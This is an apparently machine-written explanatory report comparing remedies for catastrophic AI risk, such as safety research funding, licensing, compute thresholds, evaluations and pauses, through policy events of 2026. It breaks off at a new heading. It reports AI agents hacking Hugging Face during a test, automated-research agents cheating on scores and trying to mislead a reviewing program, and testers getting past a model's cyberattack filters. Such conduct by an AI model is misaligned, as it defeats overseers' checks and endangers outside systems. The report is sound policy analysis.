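# Competing remedies for AI risk: research funding, licensing, compute thresholds, evaluations and pauses

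## What is a prognostic frame, and which remedies compete?

People who fear a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed five main remedies: money for safety research, licences for the most capable models, rules that apply above a threshold of computing power, tests for dangerous abilities, and a halt to training larger models. They agree about the danger but disagree about the remedy. In 2023 the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and the chief executives of the developers OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) cite the statement as a reason to regulate. The statement contains no remedy, which is probably one reason so many rivals could sign it.

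Sociologists who study social movements call a proposed remedy a prognostic frame. It is a movement's account of what to do about a problem and who should do it, not a forecast like a doctor's prognosis. The term "frame" comes from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who used it to mean a scheme of interpretation that helps people pick out and label what happens around them.

### The three framing tasks

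In 1988 the American sociologists David Snow and Robert Benford divided framing by social movements into three tasks, and *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) reviewed the research that followed. Diagnostic framing identifies a problem and assigns blame for it. Prognostic framing proposes a solution, or at least a plan of attack. Motivational framing gives people reasons to join in by addressing how bad and how urgent the problem is, whether action can work, and whether they have a duty to act. PauseAI, a campaign group founded in 2023, does all three within a few lines of *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. It identifies catastrophic risk as the problem and a pause as the remedy, and it tells potential backers that it can organise supporters "fast enough to make a difference".

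Benford and Snow report that a movement's diagnosis tends to narrow the remedies it considers reasonable, citing three studies in support, though they treat this as an open empirical question. A match between diagnosis and remedy doesn't show which shaped the other, because an organisation that already favours a remedy can pick a diagnosis to suit it.

The match between problem and remedy appears in writing about AI. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one manifesto from each of three camps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that expects a misaligned superintelligence to destroy humanity, wants governments to halt AI development or regulate it strictly. The investor Marc Andreessen sees stagnation as the enemy and wants regulators not to interfere. The Distributed AI Research Institute focuses on present harm to marginalised communities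 and defends their right to refuse harmful systems. Because the comparison uses only one text per camp, chosen for its prominence, it illustrates the pattern but doesn't measure how common it is.

Those three camps disagree about what the problem is. People who agree on the problem can still disagree about the remedy. Benford and Snow also observe that people who agree on the nature of a problem may not agree on its cause. Peace groups of the 1980s all feared nuclear war but disagreed about whether to blame runaway technology, the arms industry or the superpowers. Someone who fears an AI catastrophe may likewise blame missing scientific knowledge, competition between companies, or the ignorance of regulators, and each of these causes suggests a different remedy.

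According to Benford and Snow, remedies are also one of the main ways in which organisations within a movement differ. Their example is the American movement against the death penalty, which Herbert Haines studied in 1996. It had split into abolitionists, who wanted to end capital punishment, and litigators, who worked to save their clients one at a time. The two wings still dealt with each other and recognised that they needed each other, but they wanted different things from the state and used different techniques. Campaigners who want to stop the training of larger AI models resemble the abolitionists, and specialists who test each new model resemble the litigators. The comparison is imperfect because nobody can count the catastrophes that a test averted in the way that a litigator can count the clients who are still alive.

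Research on AI movements has mostly focused on divisions other than those between competing remedies. Taleghani and Faik (2024), in *Contesting the Rise of Artificial Intelligence*, examined the websites of 39 movement organisations and found tension between frames about present harms and frames about future ones, while diagnoses and remedies complemented each other. Their grid groups all remedies for future harm together, so it would not show a disagreement over whether to adopt licensing or a pause. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, analysed 371,312 newspaper articles and about 1.4 million social media posts, and conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals. They identified three debates, of which the closest to policy is whether to slow AI development down or speed it up. The narrower choice between a licence and a threshold seems to be a matter for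 specialists.

### Counterframing

Counterframing is an attempt to rebut, undermine or neutralise someone else's account of a problem or its solution. In his manifesto, for example, Andreessen dismisses critics of unregulated technology as "Luddites" or "communists", as Oldenburg and Papyshev note. Benford and Snow use a separate term, frame dispute, for disagreement within a movement over diagnosis or remedy.

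Opponents who counterframe can put a movement on the defensive, but they often also force it to work out its remedy more clearly. Chinese students in 1989 expected the state to call them counterrevolutionaries, so they took care to present their demands as reforms. It is less clear what decides such contests. Benford and Snow concede that the studies they reviewed came close to the tautology that the winners are those whose frames resonated most.

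### Frontier models, training compute and evaluations

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability at the time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) adds danger to the definition, using the term for highly capable general models that *could* have abilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. The definition says "could" because several of the duties the paper proposes apply before anyone knows what a model can do. It excludes narrow systems, however harmful, such as a program that searches only for toxic molecules.

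Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. Most of these are floating-point operations (FLOP), that is, additions and multiplications of numbers with a decimal point. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give a worked example with the Nvidia A100, a processor for AI training that performs up to 312 trillion operations a second. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one A100 performs

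312 × 10¹² × 604,800 ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations

in a week. The European Union's AI Act has a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which at that rate would take some 53,000 of these processors a week. In practice it would take more, since processors in a real training run do not reach their peak speed.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. For example, testers may check whether a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, or whether it deceives the people who supervise it.

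### The five remedies

Funding safety research means paying people to solve technical problems, above all how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend (alignment research). *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) sets out an agenda for such research, but warns that many research directions are "dual purpose", meaning that people with poor judgement could use the results to make matters worse.

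Licensing forbids a developer to train or release a model until an authority gives permission, much as a drug company may not sell a drug before approval. Registration is weaker because it only requires the developer to tell the authority about the model. Anderljung and colleagues also distinguish licensing from supervision, under which an authority penalises breaches after they happen.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. Heim and Koessler recommend using it only as a first filter. A developer that crosses it would notify the authorities and test the model, and the test results would help determine which safeguards the model needs.

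Evaluation serves as a remedy when someone has to act on the results. Several developers have published frontier safety frameworks, which are policies that state which safeguards apply at which levels of capability.

A moratorium, or pause, halts the training or release of models above some level, either temporarily or permanently. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The non-profit's later statement, in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans.

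| Remedy | Who must act | What triggers the duty | Who bears the burden of proof | Cost to a developer | Diagnosis it presupposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research funding | Governments, donors, companies | Nothing; funders choose | Nobody | None, unless it pays for the research | Nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI safe |
| Licensing | Developer and licensing authority | A plan to train or release a frontier model | Developer, in advance | Assessments, security, delay, possible refusal | Companies skimp on safety, and penalties come too late |
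| Compute threshold | Developer, then regulator | Training compute above a set figure | Depends on the rule; the EU presumes risk above its line | Little to measure; then reports, tests and security | Danger grows with scale, and regulators cannot see it coming |
| Evaluation | Developer or outside testers | A new or more capable model | Testers, unless a rule makes the developer show safety | Staff time, access for outsiders, possible delay | Dangerous abilities appear unannounced, but tests can find them |
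| Moratorium | All developers; governments if they refuse | A model above a stated capability | Whoever wants to resume | The models it may not train or sell | Companies race ahead of anyone's ability to control the result |

The remedies overlap. In the licensing scheme of *Certified Safe* (2024), a compute threshold determines which models need permission, and experiments on the trained model determine whether the developer may release it. Supporters of different remedies can therefore agree on many of the mechanisms. They disagree about what should happen when the evidence is missing or ambiguous, as it usually is for a model that nobody has built before.

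Wasil and colleagues want to put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show that they stay below risk limits set by regulators. One of their illustrative limits is a 1 in 100,000 chance that AI-enabled biological weapons lead to a major global security risk. They take the idea from older industries. Designers of American nuclear reactors, for example, must show that they expect damage to the core less than once in 10,000 years. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a legal argument for this burden, drawing on Judge Weeramantry's dissent in the *Nuclear Tests* case at the International Court of Justice. He reasoned that the party causing a threat may hold most of the information others need about it.

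A developer may have no way of producing the proof. Wasil and colleagues themselves wrote in 2024 that research into the inner workings of models had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen an argument for safety. A regulator who held developers strictly to 1 in 100,000 might then have to refuse every application, and the licence would work as a moratorium. If the regulator instead accepted any well-written file, licensing would amount to registration. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) raises a milder version of this concern about safety cases, the structured arguments developers would use to try to show that a system is safe enough. Reviewers have to judge these subjectively and might pass an inadequate one.

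Triggers also become outdated. In *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht argues that a movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, would be unworkable today because the way developers reach dangerous capabilities keeps changing. Heim and Koessler partly agree. They want regulators to update the compute threshold and add other measures, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Research funding avoids this problem because it has no trigger, but it doesn't require developers to do anything.

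### Five steps of uptake

A remedy can go through five stages on its way into practice: officials discuss it, a legislator introduces it as a bill, companies or governments adopt it voluntarily, a law or order makes it binding, and an authority enforces it. It can skip stages. A president can issue an order without a bill, and companies often adopt a practice before a legislature considers it.

Counting a signature, a bill and an enforced law as equal successes would be misleading, because they affect developers very differently. A signatory can ignore a declaration with few consequences, and a bill obliges nobody until it passes. In September 2023 the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for an AI law, a step short of a bill. *Certified Safe* cites it as evidence of interest in Congress in comprehensive regulation. Frontier safety frameworks, which the Seoul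 AI summit of May 2024 recommended according to *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024), count as voluntary adoption. How much such a framework commits a developer to is disputed, as the title of *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) shows.

Binding rules can also have little practical effect. US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. No existing model had crossed it when *Certified Safe* appeared in August 2024, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A 2024 tally of binding rules would still have included the reporting requirement.

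A remedy may also advance by becoming weaker. If a proposal for licences enters the law as a duty to register, its supporters have moved up the scale, but with less than they first proposed. The step reached therefore means little without a note of which version of the remedy reached it.

The main dates up to 2025, with the remedy that each concerns, run as follows.

| Date | Event | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
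| June 2020 | *ARCHES* research agenda | Research |
| March 2023 | Open letter for a six-month pause | Moratorium |
| May 2023 | US Senate hearing with OpenAI's Sam Altman | Licensing |
| September 2023 | Blumenthal–Hawley framework | Licensing |
| October 2023 | US Executive Order 14110 | Compute threshold |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration, signed by 28 countries | Evaluation |
| May 2024 | Seoul AI summit | Evaluation |
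| August 2024 | EU AI Act enters into force | Compute threshold |
| January 2025 | Revocation of Executive Order 14110 | Compute threshold |
| October 2025 | Call for a ban on superintelligence | Moratorium |

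## What did funding safety research offer as a remedy?

Research funding won wide support years before the other remedies did. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which called for more research on how to keep AI "robust and beneficial". Over 8,000 people signed it that year. The signatories included Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who feared superintelligence, as well as Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, DeepMind's founders, and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", and the letter didn't ask governments to regulate AI or companies to stop developing it.

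### The 2015 agenda and its first grants

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), the letter's companion document, sorted the technical work into four areas. Verification means proving that a system meets its formal requirements, and validity means ensuring that a system that meets them doesn't still behave badly. Security means protecting the system against tampering, and control means being able to correct it once it is running.

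The hard part is getting from verification to validity. A proof about an AI system has the form "if the environment satisfies assumption φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirement ψ". The system can still do harm if φ is false in the real world or ψ is the wrong requirement. Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which can comply by emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt again. Nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial", so no proof can show that ψ is the right requirement.

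They argued that a non-negligible chance of human-level AI was enough to justify a "modest investment" in this work, just as homeowners buy insurance against a fire that will probably never happen. The analogy is imperfect because insurance pays after the fire, whereas alignment research helps only if it succeeds before someone builds the dangerous system.

The remedy therefore assumes that the problem is mainly technical, that researchers can solve it in time, and that they need money and colleagues more than rules. Russell and colleagues included law and policy in their agenda, but as subjects to study. They asked which policies were worth examining and did not recommend any.

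Elon Musk pledged $10 million within days. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said, according to the Future of Life Institute. CSER (2015), a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, said most of the money was for technical research and the rest for fields such as economics and law. In July the institute chose 37 teams from almost 300 proposals. Tegmark (2015), in *And the winners are…*, put the awards at about $7 million over three years, which comes to roughly $190,000 a team. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, supplied $1,186,000 of the total.

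The grants varied a good deal in size. Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* lists $136,000 for a study of AI weapons and $1.5 million for a research centre to be run by Oxford and Cambridge. *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) reports that the institute gave another $2 million of Musk's money to ten projects on artificial general intelligence in a second round in 2018.

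### The money since 2015

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, became the field's best-known funder. By the end of 2024 it had made about $336 million in AI safety grants, about 12% of its total giving, according to Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*, a machine-compiled database that relies here on someone else's analysis. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that its giving across all causes grew by over 50% in 2025.

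Individual grants are much larger than they were in 2015. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the funder's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for one research non-profit, Redwood Research. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that FAR.AI, another non-profit, secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025.

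Developers pay for their own safety teams and contribute to shared funds. The AI Safety Fund, which leading developers and philanthropists set up in late 2023, has over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

Governments began funding safety research later. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation opened a $20 million programme on the safety of learning systems, with Open Philanthropy sharing the cost. The UK's AI Security Institute started the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first 60 grants, from more than 800 applications across 42 countries.

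The largest public sum came in September 2026. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the two countries committed C$300 million to LawZero. Bengio founded the non-profit to build an AI system that can monitor other AI systems. Part of the money will pay for computing infrastructure.

These figures overlap and cover different periods, so adding them up would not give a reliable annual total. They are small compared with the industry's own investment. The largest technology companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and other capital equipment in 2025, more than a thousand times the whole LawZero commitment.

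It is also unclear how much a lack of money still limits the field. The Alignment Project turned away more than nine in ten applicants, but most of them failed a first assessment of criteria such as relevance and feasibility. The institute shortlisted only 101 proposals and funded 60 of them. Meanwhile, the funder behind Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* is looking for founders who will start new safety organisations and work on problems "that no one owns", so it probably has more money than good projects to fund.

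Funding isn't secure either. The UK's AI Security Institute had promised a second round for the summer of 2026, but by August its *The Alignment Project* carried a notice that a similar programme was unlikely that year, though other academic grants would follow. Private giving increasingly depends on how well the AI industry does financially. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, links the next wave of philanthropy to two stock-market listings.

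### Why almost nobody objected

Research grants don't restrict anyone. They give universities staff and equipment, and they give companies methods that they can use or ignore. Even someone who thought the danger was remote could support the research as good engineering. That is probably why LeCun and Yudkowsky could sign the same letter in 2015, and why OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic all fund the Alignment Project.

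Governments have also given other reasons for funding safety research. The UK government presented the Alignment Project as a way to encourage "trust and public confidence in AI" while AI changes public services. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, described the funding for LawZero as strengthening "sovereign AI capacity", BetaKit reported. A government can accept either argument without believing that AI could cause a catastrophe, so its support for the research is weak evidence that it holds that belief.

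On the five-step scale of uptake, research funding reached voluntary adoption almost at once and has mostly stayed there. The only obvious way to make it binding is for a legislature to require developers to spend a fixed share of their budgets on safety.

### Does the research speed up AI, and does anyone have to use it?

*ARCHES* warned that much safety research is dual purpose, and the Alignment Project's portfolio includes an example. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training. They want to make the outcome of training easier to predict, and so easier to steer towards safe behaviour. According to the AI Security Institute, they will also test whether a change to the model's design makes training faster and improves performance. Any developer would welcome those gains for commercial reasons.

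A defender of the grant can reply that companies already pay many people to look for faster training, so one more project adds little speed, while far fewer people work on predictability. This argument is persuasive for routine improvements but less so for a discovery that no company was close to making.

Commercial value also affects which safety research developers apply. Russell and colleagues observed in 2015 that even small improvements in performance can be worth large sums. Developers therefore have much more reason to adopt a safety method that makes a product more useful than one that only delays its release. Companies are also not bound by their promises of resources for safety research. In July 2023 OpenAI created a "superalignment" team and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. It disbanded the team in May 2024, after both team leaders had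 resigned.

The best defense of funding research is that it makes safeguards cheaper and gives future regulators specific measures to require. Grants from the AI Safety Fund, for instance, pay for tests of whether AI agents can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm. Grants also build expertise outside AI companies. After OpenAI's agents hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in 2026, Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped conduct an independent investigation. The investigation was useful, but no grant to Redwood could have obliged OpenAI to take precautions before the attack.

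### Can automation make the research fast enough?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff had signed the 2015 letter, later lost hope that research would arrive in time and began calling for a halt. A common reply is that AI systems will do much of the research themselves. Frontier models already help to build their successors, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asked whether they could help alignment researchers in the same way.

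The most detailed evidence so far comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026). Chen, Wen and Kirchner set AI agents to work on ten known failures, including deception, compliance with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 read the earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each attempt took about 30 minutes of training on a single processor. The agents could see one another's results and worked for up to 48 hours.

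The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap to perfect behaviour it closed on a benchmark:

closed fraction = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fraction closed across three to five benchmarks, so a method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero overall. The agents could not train on benchmark data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model. A method also failed if it made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

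Anthropic reported that the agents succeeded on all ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers paid people $150 an hour.

The human participants were 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience. Each had up to eight hours to devise a method for one of seven failures. The best automated method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the humans 20%, but the human figure averages six people's proposals. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. The humans also couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.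 Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

A developer would need a weaker model to align a stronger one, and a further experiment came closer to testing this. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Training on only about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. If so little data is enough, cost is a poor excuse for skipping alignment training. However, the researchers measured only the ten failures they had trained against, and they did not check whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

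The researchers found 39 cases of cheating among 1,601 methods (2.4%), mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. In eight cases, an agent tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposal. None of these methods became a reported result, but the researchers found the cheating partly by reading the agents' written reasoning, and a later model's reasoning might not reveal its intentions.

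The main reason for caution about speed is that all ten failures already had benchmarks. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that the most important alignment work has no such measure. Somebody must eventually judge whether all the evidence, taken together, shows that a new model is safe. The researchers think automated research could get this judgement badly wrong even if no agent is trying to sabotage it. Training rewards agents for work that human reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss.

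Agents that share the same training are also likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose five safety tests each have a one in ten chance of missing a dangerous model. If the tests are independent, all five will miss it one time in 100,000, but if they all depend on the same false assumption, that could rise to one time in ten. In most sciences a later experiment would expose the error, but here a developer might discover it only after releasing the model.

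Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to work of this kind. They also expect progress to slow as failures become harder to observe. A fault that appears only after an agent has worked for days can't be studied in 30-minute runs, and they worry that alignment will then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. More money would pay for longer experiments, but a grant-maker can't make a developer wait for the results.

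## What did model licensing mean, and did it fail?

A licensing authority, unlike a grant-maker, can make a developer wait to release a model until it has reached a decision. This requirement to wait distinguishes a licence from a duty to report or an offer of testing, and later proposals mostly dropped it.

### How a licence works

In July 2023 Anderljung and colleagues described two licences, one for training a model and one for releasing it widely. A developer would need the training licence once its plans crossed a threshold, such as a set amount of compute. The application would mostly concern the company: whether its security could prevent theft of the model, and whether it had assessed the risks before training.

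To apply for permission to release a finished model, the developer would submit tests of dangerous abilities and the findings of outside experts, which the authority would compare with specified safety standards. The authority could approve the model, refuse it, or attach conditions, for example that the developer first train the model to turn down risky requests more often. Anderljung and colleagues expected conditional approval to suit many models. The licence would last only as long as the developer kept to the standards. If someone discovered a new danger after release, the developer would have to repeat its risk assessment, and the authority could revoke the licence, as financial supervisors can revoke a bank's.

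Requiring a licence to train a model is less common than requiring one to release it. Anderljung and colleagues defended licensing training because a model can do harm before anyone sells it. A thief may steal it, the developer's own staff may use it, and some models never go on sale. American law already treats a few other activities this way. The builder of an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate to test it, and a laboratory that holds certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and submit to inspections. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face supports their argument, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test, when a licence that covered only release would not have applied.

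The authority could also license the company instead of the model. A licensed bank can open accounts without seeking approval for each one, whereas a drug company needs approval for every new drug. People who called for "licensing" in 2023 did not always say which kind they wanted, and the difference matters a great deal to a developer that releases a new model every few months.

### One model under three rules

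Suppose a developer has finished a model called Heron and finds in testing that it can discover unknown flaws in widely used software. Filters are meant to stop strangers from using this ability, but one tester gets past them in an afternoon with an oddly worded request.

If the law requires only registration, the developer sends the authority a form listing Heron's training compute and test results, including the bypass. The official who reads it may be alarmed, but she cannot delay the release, and Heron comes out on the planned date. She can warn software companies about it and, if the form turns out to be false, penalise the developer.

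Under licensing, the developer sends much the same file, but Heron stays unreleased while officials read the file. They send the application back and ask for a better filter. The developer builds one, applies again, and gets a licence on condition that it reports any further bypass within three days. When somebody finds a worse bypass the following spring, the authority suspends the licence until the developer fixes it. The developer bears the cost of each delay, even if the original bypass would have helped nobody.

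Under voluntary review, the developer chooses whether to show Heron to the government. If it does, government testers may find a second bypass that the developer missed. The developer can then fix both or release Heron as it is. A cooperative developer may well build the same filter that a licensing authority would have demanded, and do so sooner. But a developer that thinks the officials are wrong can ignore them, unless they have some other means of stopping it.

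### The proposals of 2023

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that he would create a new agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke licences. According to *Certified Safe*, he said OpenAI supported risk assessments before release as part of the licensing requirements. Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, also asked Congress for a licensing regime. He wanted guarantees of security before developers deployed their models, and he wanted the government to be able to stop them from freely sharing the most capable ones.

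Anderljung and 23 co-authors, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, were more hesitant about licensing in July. They wanted governments to start with safety standards and requirements to register and report. They saw licensing as one of several ways to enforce the standards, and thought it was justified only for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches looked inadequate. They feared that licensing the models of 2023 would be excessively burdensome.

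The framework that Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published in September made a licence conditional on risk management, testing before release, data governance and incident reporting. The licensing body could audit any company that applied. These conditions mostly governed how a company behaved, so the licence was closer to a bank's than to a drug's.

### Objections and replies

Critics suspected that licences would protect the companies that already led the field. A large developer can pay for lawyers and months of testing, while a new competitor may run out of money first. This suspicion was natural when the head of the best-known AI company asked for licences. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that regulation can increase the power of incumbents and proposed subsidies for smaller organisations. A legislature can also exempt small companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based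 Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, proposed that laws on frontier AI cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. This protects newcomers, but it assumes that a small company will not build a dangerous model. That assumption is fair while training a frontier model is very expensive, but becomes less safe as better algorithms reduce the cost.

The objection about open models is harder to answer. Developers of open models publish the weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can copy and alter the model. Revoking permission has little effect once thousands of people have downloaded it. Nor can an authority rely on filters, because users can train them out of an open model, as Leicht points out in *Locked Down*. An authority that demanded effective safeguards would therefore have to refuse open release for any model it considered dangerous. For Matheny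 this was a reason to have licences. Someone who values open models can reply that most of them fall short of the frontier and would need no licence. But according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*, Chinese open models trail the leaders by little, and compulsory American reviews could shut them out of the US market. Their developers could still publish the weights for the rest of the world, including anyone who wants to misuse them.

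Officials also need standards to measure a model against. Anderljung and colleagues admitted that no comprehensive set of tests for dangerous abilities existed in 2023, and they warned that acting too soon could lock in bad rules. They proposed developing the standards first and updating them regularly. This order is reasonable, but it means licensing has to wait for research that might take years, and the events of June 2026 suggest that the research was still far from finished.

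Regulators also need expertise, because those who know less than the companies they oversee may end up relying on them. Anderljung and colleagues called for governments to hire specialists, rotate their roles and make them wait before taking jobs in the industry. Governments have made more progress on expertise. By 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, was testing frontier models and their safeguards. A licensing authority would need many more testers, since a shortage would delay every release.

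Licensing also faces two legal obstacles in the United States. Courts may treat parts of an AI system as protected speech, and they are wary of rules that require permission to speak. They also expect Congress to clearly authorise agency rules of great economic importance. A carefully written statute would probably survive both challenges, but an agency that based a licensing system on an older law would be in a weaker position.

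### Altman's second testimony

In May 2025 Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before companies release powerful AI would be disastrous for America's lead in the technology. Two years earlier he had given the Senate nearly the opposite advice.

By then, President Trump had also revoked his predecessor's order on AI, and the committee was discussing how to stay ahead of China. Licensing had lost its most prominent supporter in the industry, but Altman's reversal is poor evidence about whether licences would work, because he had commercial and political reasons for both positions.

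OpenAI changed its position again in June 2026, when it called in a policy paper for compulsory testing of the most powerful models by CAISI before release. The Decoder attributed this partly to real concern about safety and partly to business interest, since such reviews favour large, well-funded companies. Compulsory testing differs from approval because a law can require a developer to submit a model for testing and still let it release the model whatever the testers find.

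### The order of June 2026

The Trump administration came to office opposed to anything resembling a licence. It changed course after April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos could find serious flaws in software. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* cites reports that an early, unsigned draft of an executive order would have made review before release mandatory. A May draft allowed the government up to 90 days with each model. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and Trump rejected the May draft.

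He signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, would decide which models qualified, using a classified benchmark of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify a model. Developers and officials would jointly choose which partners got early access.

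*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This disclaimer limits only what officials may do under that section, and another clause preserves federal agencies' existing powers under other laws. Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

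### The export licence for Fable and Mythos

Anthropic had released two versions of one model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong filters against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer filters, and only a small group of organisations could use it for cyberdefence. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's filters. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

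On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export licence for both models. Export controls normally restrict what a company sends abroad. This letter also covered any foreign national who used the models inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the department gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

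The legal basis was novel. The department cited a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies, and another to require a licence when a product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these powers to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that giving someone remote access to software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to bring remote access under the controls, which would hardly be necessary if the department already had that power. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

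Anthropic chose to negotiate. On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June, after 18 days, it withdrew the licence requirement for both models. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department did so after Anthropic agreed to security commitments that included earlier government access to new models, rapid reports of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a post in which Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

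The shutdown probably did not make anyone safer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same attack code. If so, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere. Anthropic was defending its own product, but other researchers can check the claim because many of the models it named are publicly available. The company also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it causes more refusals of harmless programming requests.

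The dispute showed that licensing still lacked a standard its critics had said was missing in 2023. Anthropic observed that developers and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass is. It proposed scoring each one on four points: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it permits, how much work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. Amazon's technique would presumably have scored low on the first point. With a scale like this, officials might have asked for the better filter without shutting down the model, but they would have needed someone other than the developer to tell them how the bypass scored.

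### GPT-5.6 and the claim of de facto licensing

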